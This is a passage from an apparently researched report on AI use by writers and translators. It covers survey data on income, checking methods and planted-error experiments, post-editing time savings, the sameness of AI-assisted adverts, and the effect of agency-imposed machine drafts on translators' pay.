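Orbit Media's respondents gave times for a specific task, which may be a better basis for an estimate than a general impression. In 2025, AI users said a typical article took 3 hours and 24 minutes, and non-users said 3 hours and 48 minutes. The difference is about 10 percent, well below the Gotham average. This figure is imprecise because only about 35 of the 688 respondents did not use AI, and they may have written different kinds of article. All these numbers are writers' own estimates, which can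 differ a lot from measured productivity.

### Why do advanced users earn more?

Advanced users in the Gotham survey had a median income of $120,100, 64 percent more than the $73,400 of non-users. Bernoff tells writers that the most intensive users are becoming more productive and, in some cases, earning more. The figures don't show that a non-user could earn another $47,000 by taking up AI.

The people in between are the best reason for doubt:

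| Group | What they do with AI | Median income |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Use it daily, and for at least six kinds of task a week | $120,100 |
| Basic | Use it for three to five kinds of task a week | $100,000 |
| Dabblers | Use it sometimes, or for up to two kinds of task a week | $101,200 |
| Non-users | Use it rarely or never | $73,400 |

Dabblers often use AI for a single task, such as finding titles, yet they earn about 38 percent more than non-users, a difference of $28,000 a year. Such limited use seems unlikely to explain that gap. Dabblers also earn slightly more than basic users, who do more with AI. If AI itself were raising incomes, we would expect them to rise more steadily from one group to the next.

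The groups also do different jobs. More than half of the journalists were non-users and 6 percent were advanced users, while 26 percent of content marketers were advanced. If, hypothetically, content marketers earned $110,000 and journalists $70,000 whether or not they used AI, comparing advanced users with non-users would show a large income gap even though AI had not raised anyone's pay. The survey report does not compare incomes within each profession, which would be a fairer test.

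Income could also affect AI use. A well-paid writer can more easily afford several subscriptions and take the time to learn the tools, and a large company may both pay a high salary and provide the software. The groups were similar in age and share of women, and advanced users spent only two more hours a week writing and editing than non-users, so these factors do not explain the difference in AI use.

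The survey asked freelancers and people in small agencies whether AI had changed their income. Among the advanced users, the group with the highest median income, 25 percent said AI had raised their income and 31 percent said it had lowered it. Finding out whether AI actually raised anyone's income would require following the same writers over time, or at least asking what they earned before they started using it.

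## How do they check what the model produces?

Translators, editors and copywriters describe many ways of checking a model's output, from comparing every sentence with the original to asking a second chatbot the same question. No survey seems to have measured how often they use each one. Experiments suggest that trained people miss many errors. In *QE4PE*, by Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), professional translators who corrected machine drafts without extra help fixed only 44 percent of the serious errors the researchers had planted.

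### The checks professionals describe

A translator's most thorough check is to compare every sentence with the original. The translation standard ISO 17100 requires a second person to do this, but a freelancer working alone often has nobody to ask. A legal translator interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues compared drafting with AI to boiling something on the stove: "You can't turn your back to it."

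Reading the translation without the original is quicker and good for finding stiff sentences, but people can also do it unintentionally. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) cites earlier research in which translation students corrected a machine draft almost without looking at the original unless someone made them read it first.

To check terms, translators look for evidence outside the model. One of Chechelnitsky and colleagues' interviewees cross-references a model's output with a CAT tool, which shows how earlier translations handled the same words. Another compares answers from ChatGPT and Claude. Models learn from many of the same texts, so their mistakes are probably related, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence that a term is right. Two models that each got one term in five wrong would both be wrong on one term in 25 if their mistakes were unrelated,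 and on more if they tended to get the same terms wrong.

One of Mao and Zheng's interviewees tries search engines and printed dictionaries first and turns to AI only when they fail. This avoids most of the model's errors, but the terms left for AI are the hardest to find in published sources.

Copywriters often have no original to compare with, so they have to check facts, quotations and references one by one. Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) surveyed 301 professional writers in January and February 2025 for *Surveying Professional Writers on AI*. The main drawbacks the writers reported were unnatural language, factual errors and made-up references. Fewer than 2 percent felt unable to recognise AI-generated text, but recognising it is of limited use for checking, because a sentence can sound human and still contain the wrong date. The writers all worked for Toloka, a platform that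 supplies data to AI developers, so they may know the models' weaknesses better than most writers do.

Some translators limit what they ask the model for. Chechelnitsky and colleagues' interviewees tended to think that only trained professionals should use these tools, since professionals can spot the errors. This rule is sensible for drafting but harder to follow in research, because people mostly look up things they do not know.

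| Check | What it can miss | Evidence that people do it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing every sentence with the original | Wrong terms that the translator does not recognise as wrong | Standard practice, but no count for AI drafts |
| Reading the result without the original | Omissions and changes of meaning | Research on students |
| Tracing terms, facts and quotations to published sources | Mistakes in the sources | Individual accounts |
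| Asking the model for sources | Links that do not support the answer | One interviewee of Chechelnitsky and colleagues |
| Comparing several systems | Mistakes the systems share | The same interviewee |
| Tracking the model's changes | Errors the model left in the text | Researchers testing ChatGPT on a short story |
| Using AI only where one could spot an error | Errors that people wrongly expect to notice | Several interviewees of Chechelnitsky and colleagues |

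### What one term costs to check

Suppose a translator needs 10 minutes to research a term by hand. Asking a model takes 1 minute and checking its answer takes 3. One answer in five is wrong, and the translator then has to do the 10-minute search after all. The average time per term is

1 + 3 + (1/5 × 10) = 6 minutes

The model saves 4 minutes per term, but the saving disappears if its answers are worse or take longer to check.

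| Wrong answers | Time to check one answer | Average time per term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 3 in 5 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 2 in 5 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 50 | 3 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

A model can be a great help with common engineering terms and useless for a rare legal one, because some terms take much longer to check. To use invented figures, a translator may find a screw in a manufacturer's catalogue in a minute but need an hour to confirm a term from an old inheritance law, and by then the translator has done most of the search by hand.

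The last row is the best case, but it also makes checking feel pointless. A translator takes 150 minutes to check the answers for a job with 50 terms. If one answer in five is wrong, the translator finds ten errors, or one every 15 minutes. If one in 50 is wrong, the translator finds a single error in the same 150 minutes, and many people would stop checking long before they reached it. Whether they should stop depends on the term, since the wrong name for a drug can do far more harm than the wrong name for a tent peg.

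The sum also assumes that the check catches every wrong answer, which is optimistic.

### Why fluent errors are hard to see

Older machine translation was often recognizable by its clumsy grammar, but a current model can make a serious mistake in a well-written sentence. If it leaves something out, the translation can still look right. For example, nothing in "burns for 60 minutes" shows that the German original included "up to". If it invents a term, it usually builds the word the way real terms are built, so only a search will show that nobody uses it. A shift in meaning, such as "acknowledged" for "said", is noticeable only when someone compares the sentence with the original.

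Scourneau and De Faria Pires tested how much fluency matters. They had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice, once with a plain instruction and once with a request for varied vocabulary and natural French structures. Twelve master's students then had 110 minutes to correct one version or the other.

| | Plainer draft | More idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
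| Share the students left untouched | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Share they corrected successfully | 30.6% | 15.2% |

The more idiomatic draft started with seven fewer errors than the plainer one, but the students left about 17 errors untouched in it, compared with about 15 in the plainer draft. In a passage about a war that had horrified "European populations", the idiomatic draft translated the phrase as "opinions publiques" (public opinion), dropping "European". Three of the six students who worked on that draft did not restore the word.

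The students had little training in post-editing, and each group had only six. The two sets of errors also differed, probably because asking for natural French removes literal translations, which are easy to notice, and leaves mistakes that are harder to spot. That would raise the share of missed errors even if both groups were equally alert. It would not explain why more errors remained in total, though a difference of two errors between such small groups could be chance.

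A draft also influences how its reader thinks about the original, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A translator working from scratch has to decide what "European populations" means in French, but one who has already read "opinions publiques" in a draft only has to decide whether that phrase, which sounds fine, is acceptable.

Who people think wrote a draft can also affect how they check it. In Cao and Zhou's *Human or machine?* (2026), 60 master's students in China rated and corrected two translations, one by a person and one by AI, with the labels swapped for half of the students. The students trusted a translation less and changed it more when they thought it came from AI, even when the quality was equivalent. If professionals behave the same way, they will check a machine draft less carefully when they believe a colleague wrote it. Cao and Zhou cite earlier work suggesting that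 professionals have their own biases, which can be as entrenched as beginners'.

### What professionals missed in QE4PE

Sarti and colleagues tested whether software that highlights the words most likely to be wrong helps post-editors. Their experiment involved 42 professionals. Six corrected the machine-translated drafts in advance to show where the problems were, 24 did the main post-editing task, and 12 judged the results. The 24 post-editors worked from English into Italian or Dutch on 51 short medical research summaries and social media posts, about 6,800 words in total. The drafts came from NLLB, a dedicated machine translation system, rather than an LLM.

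Each translator worked under one of four conditions, with three translators per language in each:

- no highlights
- highlights on words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed
- highlights from xCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights where the translation system itself had been uncertain

None of the highlights made translators consistently faster. The researchers compared translators' work with highlights to their later work without them. With highlights, two-thirds were slower on medical texts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts. Highlights mark where to check but don't shorten the check itself. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators may stop to research a highlighted medical term, while they can fix an awkward phrase in a post in seconds.

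Italian translators changed more of the text when it had highlights, 12 to 16 percent compared with 5 percent without them. Dutch translators changed less, 9 to 11 percent compared with 14 percent, and made most of those changes in the highlighted places. To test whether the highlights marked real problems or merely prompted people to edit, the researchers checked whether translators who had never seen the highlights changed the same passages. With the Dutch highlights based on earlier human corrections, translators were 4.3 times as likely to change highlighted text as the rest when they could see the highlights, and 2.6 times as likely when they could not. The highlights therefore marked real problems, but seeing them also made translators more likely to edit those passages.

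The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as a reversed verb, a wrong name or two swapped numbers.

| Highlights | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| From earlier human corrections | 65% | 63% |
| From xCOMET | 62% | 60% |
| From the system's own uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Highlights raised the share of errors that translators fixed by 16 to 19 percentage points. But in the bottom row, translators left 40 percent of the planted errors uncorrected even though every one was highlighted. False alarms are one likely reason. These highlights covered 16 percent of the Italian text and 20 percent of the Dutch, and much of that text was fine. Several translators complained about this, and one group of comments described the highlights as "more of an eye distraction".

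One planted error changed "no significant differences" in a medical summary to "significant differences". Three of the six translators without highlights restored the "no", and those with highlights did no better. Another planted error swapped numbers, which one in six translators fixed without highlights, compared with two to four in six with them.

There is a hint of over-reliance, with translators trusting a passage because the tool had not highlighted it. xCOMET missed a phrase that did not belong in the text. All six translators without highlights removed the phrase, but only three of the six with xCOMET's highlights did. xCOMET also missed two wrong acronyms, and translators with its highlights did slightly better on those than translators without highlights, so the evidence for over-reliance comes from one phrase.

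The results for errors in general are also mixed. In a sample of 148 passages, the judges found 55 major errors in the Italian machine drafts. After editing without highlights, an average of 19 remained. With highlights from human corrections, 6 remained, but with the two automatic kinds, 28 and 42 did. In Dutch, translators with highlights from human corrections did worse than those with none. With three translators in each condition, one careless or very careful person could produce such differences. The improvement on planted errors is more consistent, but it does not show that highlights improve a translation overall.

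### Models that check other models' translations

Highlights leave the translator to work out what is wrong, but an LLM can also propose a correction. *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works better. Eight professional English-to-Dutch translators, most with more than ten years' experience, each corrected eight texts of about 200 words, and every text contained two planted errors. They corrected two texts without help, two with highlights from xCOMET, two with highlights from an LLM called xTower, and two with xTower's highlights and suggested corrections.

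As in *QE4PE*, the help made no measurable difference to speed or overall quality, but translators fixed more of the planted errors with it. They fixed 62.5 percent without help, about 91 percent with either kind of highlight, and 84 percent when they also saw corrections. Each translator saw only four planted errors under each condition, so the gap between 91 and 84 percent is about two errors in total and may be due to chance.

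The highlights would have helped less if the tools had produced them alone. xCOMET found 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower found 10, and the researchers marked the rest by hand. If translators fix 91 percent of highlighted errors and 62.5 percent of the others, a tool that finds 10 or 11 of the 16 would raise the share of errors fixed to about 80 percent. The figure could be lower if translators read unmarked passages less carefully.

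xTower had also written the drafts it was correcting. A model may repeat its own misunderstandings when it checks its own work, which is a reason to use a different one as the checker. It is a small model by current standards, and a leading model would probably find more of the planted errors. Better detection might not solve the problem of attention, however, since the translators in *QE4PE* ignored many correct warnings.

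The translators preferred corrections to highlights. Seven of the eight said the corrections helped them find errors, and they accepted about half of the suggestions, with individual rates ranging from 27 to 77 percent. A correction is quicker to judge than a highlight because it shows what the supposed error is. Wrong corrections also seemed less annoying than wrong highlights, because translators could treat them as a matter of taste.

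The seven assistants in Wang and colleagues' tool are also meant to make a model's objections clearer. Some of the translators who tried the tool said it helped them catch problems they might have missed. The researchers measured the quality of the finished translations but did not plant errors, so nobody knows how many problems both the assistants and the translators missed.

### Do people check as thoroughly as they think?

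Professionals generally say they check a lot. Some of Mao and Zheng's interviewees said their jobs were moving towards fact-checking, reviewing and quality control, and most of the Danish communication professionals said they almost always edited AI output extensively. But extensive editing doesn't necessarily include checking facts, since a copywriter can rewrite every sentence of a product page and still keep the wrong battery life.

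In Mao and Zheng's questionnaire, translators rated their own ability to judge accuracy and to find and correct a model's errors. The questionnaire did not test that ability or cover how often they used it. Translators may have rated themselves highly because they were skilled or because they never learned of the errors they missed.

The experiments give a reason to distrust such self-assessments. In van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, five of the eight translators felt the highlights had made no difference to finding errors, although the group fixed far more errors with them. Most of the translators in *QE4PE* also said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. People cannot easily judge this, because they do not know which errors they overlooked when working without help.

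None of this proves that professionals miss half the serious errors in their daily work. No study seems to have asked people how thoroughly they check and then counted what the same people missed. The experiments also lacked some normal safeguards. The translators had none of the usual CAT tool features, some of which warn of mismatched numbers, and no colleague read their work afterwards. The medical texts in *QE4PE* did not go to medical specialists, which may be why everyone working without highlights left three of the planted acronyms uncorrected.

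Other features of the experiments should have made people more careful than usual. Participants knew that researchers would examine their work, and van Tellingen and colleagues set no time limit. A translator working to a deadline may check less. The best test would be to plant errors in ordinary paid jobs, with the translators agreeing to this in advance and someone removing any errors they missed before delivery.

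### Who answers for an undetected error?

The professionals interviewed mostly assume that they are responsible for the model's mistakes. An academic and literary translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that if AI, DeepL or Google Translate makes a mistake, "you can't hold it accountable". A client or supervisor who questions a word is unlikely to accept a chatbot's suggestion as a justification.

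Some of Mao and Zheng's interviewees called themselves "gatekeepers" in this role, while newcomers more often used descriptions such as "scapegoats". Both take responsibility for a text they did not write, but a gatekeeper has the time and authority to stop a bad translation, while a scapegoat is blamed for an error without having had a fair chance to find it.

Who is legally responsible for an error depends on the contract and the country. A freelancer who works for an agency usually answers to the agency, which answers to the client, and the client may still have to deal with an angry customer. Many translators do not tell clients that they use AI, and a client who does not know about the machine draft cannot decide whether to pay a second person to check it against the original.

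The way clients pay can also discourage checking. A translator who charges by the word earns nothing extra for the 150 minutes spent finding one wrong term in 50. Skipping the check raises the translator's hourly earnings and leaves the client with much of the risk.

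## Does using a model save time or improve the text?

A model usually saves time on short texts. In the two largest experiments that compared people working with and without a model, using one cut the time by 31 percent and 40 percent, and graders liked the results at least as much. Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither measured the fact-checking that paid work often requires. A model can make a text more fluent but also more like everyone else's, so its effect on quality is harder to sum up.

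### What people say and what work logs show

Writers in the Gotham survey thought AI made them 31 percent more productive on average. Writing 31 percent more per hour means spending about 24 percent less time on each text, so this estimate is a little lower than the experimental results. But a writer who drafts an article with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without AI.

In *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (Al-wagieh and Shormani, 2026), 30 professional translators corrected and rated ChatGPT-4's translations of passages from novels and plays. Al-wagieh and Shormani conclude that AI makes translation faster, but they too base this on translators' answers to a questionnaire rather than on timings.

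In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed work logs from real jobs, covering 90 million words that 879 freelance linguists translated or revised for the agency TranslateMedia between January 2019 and June 2021. About 24 million of those words were post-edited machine translation from a system that learned from the translators' corrections. The logs predate ChatGPT, so they contain no chatbot drafts.

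On average, post-editors completed 66 percent more words per hour than people translating from scratch, so each word took roughly 40 percent less time. The results varied widely by language pair. Post-editing was 130 percent faster from English into French but 7 percent slower from English into Swedish.

Post-editing into Polish appeared to be 18 percent faster than translating from scratch, but the gain disappeared once Terribile removed extreme speeds from both groups. Those extremes made up 11 percent of the post-editing jobs and averaged 2,522 words an hour. The fastest, at 9,721 words an hour, was almost certainly a recording error, since the post-editor would barely have had time to read the two texts, let alone change a fifth of the translation. In the other 89 percent of jobs, post-editors averaged 520 words an hour, compared with 544 for people translating from scratch.

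Post-editing probably saves less time in general than the logs indicate. Project managers and clients chose which texts to post-edit, and tended to pick well-structured, repetitive ones. The timer also excluded pauses of more than two minutes, including those spent on research. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes of translating and 30 of unlogged research, and a machine draft cuts the translating to 36 minutes. The logged time falls by 40 percent, but the total working time falls by only 27 percent.

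A second linguist revised every text, and these revisers also worked 38 percent faster on post-edited translations. This may be because the texts were easier or the translations better. Terribile also suggests that some revisers may regard post-editing as inferior work and check it less carefully. If so, some of the time was saved by lowering quality.

### What happened when researchers assigned the tool

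Experiments avoid the problem of managers choosing the easy texts, because researchers assign access to the model at random. The best known is Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In January and February 2023, the two MIT economists gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as a press release or a delicate email. The participants included marketers and grant writers, but also consultants, data analysts, managers and human resources staff.

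All participants did a first task without help. Half then signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and could use it for a second task. People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and those with it took 11 minutes less. Experienced professionals, who did not know which texts came from which group, graded the ChatGPT group's work 18 percent higher.

Most people who used ChatGPT edited its text little or not at all. A third of them reported submitting its first answer unchanged. Those who edited the text were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in. Unedited ChatGPT texts scored as well as edited ones, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. The experiment therefore compared participants' own writing with ChatGPT's more than it tested how well people write with ChatGPT's help.

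The tasks required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. If a real press release needs 11 minutes of fact-checking that the writer would not otherwise have done, that cancels the time saved. Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in ordinary work. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT in their jobs said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their work. Newer models can search the web and read a company's documents, which makes this less of a problem, but writers still have to check the text.

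In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) reports the largest experiment on translation, with 300 translators recruited through the freelance marketplaces Freelancer and Fiverr. All had at least a year's professional experience and translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each completed a first task unaided, then translated five more texts of roughly 100 words, either unaided or with one of 13 LLMs. The largest of these was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024.

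Translators took ten minutes per text without a model and just under seven with one, a saving of 31 percent. Their average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71 out of 7. This difference could be due to chance, although it is statistically significant after adjusting for the language and the text. Translators produced only 108 of the 1,500 translations without a model, so the true time saving could be anywhere from about 14 to 48 percent.

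Merali had much more data for comparing the models with one another. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, translators needed 12.3 percent less time and their grades rose by a quarter of a point. Today's leading models are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the saving on such texts is probably larger now. The saving has a limit, because someone still has to read the translation. Terribile estimates that a fast reader who corrects nothing could get through at most 9,900 words an hour of an original and its draft.

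The newest studies do not show how much larger the saving has become. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, covered consulting, data analysis and management tasks instead. Everyone in Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment used AI, so it offers no comparison with unaided work. Nobody seems to have run a comparable timed experiment with professional editors, so the evidence on how much time they save comes mostly from their own estimates.

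### Why the gains vary

The quality of the draft makes a large difference. In *Extending CREAMT* (Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues, 2025), four professional literary translators worked on passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, from English into Italian. Each translated one passage from scratch and corrected drafts of three others, each produced by a different model.

| Draft | Total time | Edits per 100 words |
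|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64 minutes | 54 |
| Mistral-7B, trained further on literary texts | 87 minutes | 71 |
| None | 116 minutes | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 minutes | 52 |

The translators saved 44 percent of their time with GPT-4 and none with GPT-3.5. The small Mistral model also did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that training on the right kind of text can make up for a model's smaller size. The exact figures mean little because there were only four translators and each draft used different passages, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is large.

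The number of corrections is a poor predictor of how long they take. Translators made slightly more edits to GPT-4's drafts than to GPT-3.5's but finished in about half the time. In the agency's logs, Terribile also found only a weak relationship between post-editors' speed and how much of the text they changed. A translator can replace a wrong name throughout a document in seconds but may spend ten minutes changing two words of a joke.

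A simple sum shows how the draft, the text and the checking combine. Suppose a translation of 50 sentences takes 120 minutes from scratch. With a model, it takes

time = checking the whole draft + (50 × share of sentences that need repair × minutes per repair)

| Text (invented figures) | Checking | Sentences needing repair | Time per repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 40 minutes | 10% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
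| Manual with many rare terms | 90 minutes | 10% | 2 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Novel | 50 minutes | 60% | 3 minutes | 140 minutes |

A better model leaves less to repair, which would help the novelist's translator most. It helps much less with the second manual, where checking terms takes nearly all the time. The highlights in *QE4PE* did not reliably shorten such checks either.

The time saved also depends on the languages involved, even in controlled tests. Terribile cites a 2019 experiment with banking and finance texts in which machine drafts raised translators' speed from 585 to 934 words an hour for German into French, but only from 453 to 495 for German into Italian. Some of the variation comes from the translator, though Terribile adds in a summary for the Chartered Institute of Linguists that even the same translator's speed differed greatly from one text to another.

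The interface also affects how much time a model saves. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, translators worked faster with the purpose-built tool than with a chat window, and the time saved grew as they worked through the sentences. A short trial may therefore understate how much time a well-designed tool can save once people are used to it.

### Weaker and stronger workers

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people whose first text got low grades scored one or two points higher, out of seven, on a second text written with ChatGPT, and saved about ten minutes. People whose first text got high grades saved about as much time, but their writing did not improve. The average improvement of 18 percent is therefore too low for the first group and too high for the second.

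The gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed a great deal with ChatGPT. Without it, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 (1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly). With ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14. Most participants who used it handed in similar, lightly edited ChatGPT texts, so their own ability had less effect on the grade. The narrower gap therefore does not mean that the weaker writers had learned to write.

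Merali found a similar pattern among translators. For every tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators who had been slower than the median on the first task cut their time by 21.1 percent, or about 90 seconds per text, and the faster half cut theirs by 4.9 percent, or about 21 seconds. Both percentages seem to be based on the same average time. Because the slower group took longer to begin with, the difference is probably less than fourfold when each group's saving is compared with its own average time.

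Speed is also a doubtful measure of skill. Merali calls the slower half "low-skill", but a slow translator may be inexperienced or may check every term twice. If a careful translator becomes much faster with a model, that may be because they are checking less.

Using a model is more likely to save experienced copywriters and translators time than to improve their text, at least with the models in these experiments. Writers who are better than the model have to rewrite its text to reach their usual standard. As models improve, fewer people will be better than the model, and using one may improve the work of people who saw no improvement in 2023.

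### Accuracy, style and creativity

The large experiments provide little evidence about accuracy. Noy and Zhang left out fact-checking because it would have made the tasks artificial or the grading too expensive. Merali used professional translators as graders, but the results combine accuracy with everything else in one overall grade. A translation that wrongly added or dropped a "not" could score well if both the translator and the grader missed the error. The planted errors in *QE4PE* showed that such mistakes are easy to miss.

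A model can also spoil the style of a text that was already good. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), models asked to revise human translations rewrote 87 to 99 percent of them, while human post-editors changed 52.2 percent of their segments. The models tended to leave overly literal sentences alone and rewrite freer ones, which are often those a translator has thought about most. The study tested Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which people can run on their own computers, and the leading chatbots may rewrite less.

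To measure creativity, Castaldo and colleagues had two linguists mark places in Atwood's novel that invite a creative solution, and then the places where the Italian departed creatively from the original wording. They multiplied the proportion of creative departures by an automatic quality score:

creativity = proportion of creative departures × quality score × 100%

Corrected GPT-4 drafts scored 26.5 percent, about the same as translations from scratch (25.5 percent), while corrected GPT-3.5 drafts scored 20.1 percent. Quality scores were almost the same for all versions, so the differences mainly reflect how many departures the linguists counted. The percentages do not measure whether Italian readers would enjoy the translations.

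A bad draft can prompt a good idea, as it did with "pleeblands", Atwood's invented word for the cities. Mistral's draft had "le plebe", which loses the invention, and the translator who corrected it came up with "terre di plebelandia". The translator who started from scratch wrote "plebopoli". Both translators' solutions are creative, but "terre di plebelandia" keeps more of the draft's word. A passable draft might not have prompted a new idea.

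An earlier study by Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), summarised by Castaldo and colleagues, found that translations from scratch were consistently more creative than both raw and post-edited machine translation. That study used neural machine translation, which tends to be more literal than an LLM. The newer result is encouraging for translators who use a strong model, but it comes from four translators and one novel, which are too few to overturn the older finding.

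Studies of unedited output are less favourable to LLMs. Slator's *Large Language Models No Match for Humans in Literary Translation Study Finds* reports on research from October 2024 in which professional translators clearly preferred human literary translations. The models' versions were more literal and less varied, though GPT-4o did much better than older models. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of instructions to ChatGPT. A minimal request to translate creatively worked best, but no instruction brought the results close to human translation in most of the languages. These findings concern the models of 2024 and 2025, and a translator who rewrites a draft can still add what it lacks.

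### Better adverts that resemble each other

Sameness is noticeable only when someone compares many texts. Ju and Aral (2025) compared 11,024 adverts in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. In October 2024, they asked 2,234 Americans to write adverts for a think tank's annual report. They recruited the participants from the general public through a survey platform, so few were likely to have been copywriters.

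Each participant worked for 40 minutes with either another participant or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but only the person could submit the advert. People with an AI partner produced 50 percent more adverts each, or about two more per session.

The experiment compared pairs of people with people who each had an AI partner, so it does not show that AI makes a copywriter 50 percent faster than working alone. Two people had to agree before submitting an advert, while a person with an AI partner could decide alone. The human pairs also produced more adverts per team, so the AI replaced only part of what a second person contributed.

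Other members of the public rated the text of adverts made with AI about 0.3 points higher out of seven, and the images about 0.1 points lower. The researchers also measured how similar the texts were, using software to convert each one into numbers representing its meaning and then calculating its distance from its group's average. The texts written with AI were more alike, and people who left more of the writing to the AI produced text that was rated higher but was more similar.

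Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times in early 2025. The two groups' adverts did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or how long people spent reading the report. Adverts with better text did get more clicks, and the researchers estimate that the AI teams' advantage in text raised the click rate by about 1 percent, which is about 14 extra clicks per million views on top of the average 1,400.

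The comparison on X could not show the full harm of adverts sounding alike, because all the adverts were for the same report. If rival companies use the same model and their adverts begin to sound alike, each may have better text than before but find it harder to stand out. Some of the similarity in the experiment may also come from giving every team the same model and instructions. Copywriters with different briefs and their own ideas would probably get more varied results, although GPT-4o's successors may still overuse certain phrases.

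### Where the saved time goes

Participants in these experiments benefited differently from working faster because the researchers paid them differently. Merali paid translators a fixed sum for the whole set of texts, plus a bonus for each very good translation. Faster and better work therefore raised their earnings per minute, by 16.1 percent for every tenfold increase in the model's training compute. Noy and Zhang mostly paid participants for finished tasks, so someone who saved 11 minutes could stop earlier. In the advertising experiment, everyone worked for 40 minutes and received $9, apart from two people who won $100 prizes. With an AI partner, most of them produced more adverts but gained no extra money or free time.

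Suppose a freelance translator charges €120 for a job that takes three hours, or €40 an hour. If a model saves 31 percent of the time, the job takes about two hours and four minutes, and the hourly income rises to €58. But if the client also cuts the price by 31 percent, the translator still earns €40 an hour and needs more jobs to earn the same in a week. If the price stays the same but the translator has no other work, the job still brings in €120 and leaves nearly an hour free.

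An employee on a fixed salary who saves an hour may gain neither money nor free time, since the employer can assign another text. Using a model can also shift work to someone else. A copywriter who sends a model's draft after two minutes may save half an hour that an editor then spends correcting it, and an experiment that times only the copywriter would count this as a gain.

Even if workers and clients share the gains fairly, some workers could end up worse off. Zhang said in MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that it was still unclear whether such tools would raise wages for lower-paid workers or for high earners. Slow or weak workers gained most in the experiments, which suggests how lower-paid workers' wages could rise. But a fast translator paid by the word used to earn more per hour than a slow one. If a model lets the slow translator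 catch up and offer lower prices, the fast one may lose income even while working faster than before.

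## What changes when the client or agency imposes the machine draft?

When an agency imposes a machine draft, it usually lowers the price by the expected saving before the translator has seen the draft. If the draft is poor, the translator bears most of the loss. A freelancer who chooses to draft with a model can throw away a bad draft and keep the time a good one saves, at least until clients ask for a discount. Most of the research on imposed drafts is about machine translation, but the same economics apply when the agency uses an LLM.

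### The same draft, imposed and chosen

Suppose the German camping company sends an agency a 5,600-word manual. A project manager loads it into a CAT tool, where the translation memory fills in the sentences it already holds and an MT system or an LLM fills in the rest. The agency then offers the job to a freelancer at €0.06 a word, or €336, due by the end of the next working day. The freelancer receives a file with every segment already translated and corrects the translations against the German. Some agencies lock segments they consider finished, so the freelancer can't change them even when they clash with the rest of the text.

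Another translator takes the same manual directly from a client at €0.10 a word, €560 in total, and chooses to try a model. They can give it the company's glossary, test it on one page and translate the safety warnings without it. If the draft is useless, the translator has lost half an hour and starts again from the German. The post-editor can also delete a useless draft, but then has to translate from scratch for €0.06 a word.

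In the table, both translators manage 400 words an hour from scratch and 700 with a good draft. All the figures are invented.

| | Good draft | Useless draft, deleted after half an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed, €336 | 8 hours, €42 an hour | 14.5 hours, €23 an hour |
| Chosen, €560 | 8 hours, €70 an hour | 14.5 hours, €39 an hour |

The post-editor with the useless draft also misses the deadline, because the agency set it for a good one.

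Imposed drafts matter a great deal to some translators and hardly at all to others. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025), in *Translators’ Work-Related Quality of Life*, surveyed 381 members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional body, in August and September 2024. Post-editing made up 23.5 percent of their work on average, but a third did none, and for 18 percent it was more than half. The survey had no question about who had chosen the machine draft, so translators may have chosen some of this post-editing themselves.

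In Quebec, Bowker and Rodrigues came closer to asking about imposed drafts. Their late 2025 questionnaire asked translators whether their work had shifted towards post-editing or revision, such as when a client supplies a pre-translated text and asks for improvements. Among the 187 who answered, more agreed than disagreed. Translators also commonly reported clients who insist on AI tools or specify which ones to use.

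### What a lower rate does to hourly pay

The best recent figures on rates come from *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025), a survey of 176 freelancers in Belgium in the summer of 2024 and 194 in Switzerland between October 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing.

A translator who works at 400 words an hour for €0.10 a word earns €40 an hour. To earn the same at €0.06, the translator needs

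€40 ÷ €0.06 ≈ 667 words an hour

which is 67 percent faster. If the machine draft makes the translator only 30 percent faster, the speed is 520 words an hour and the pay is about €31. The translator gets through more text than before and earns €9 an hour less.

The next table repeats the sum for other discounts.

| Discount on €0.10 a word | Extra speed needed to earn €40 an hour | Hourly pay if 30% faster |
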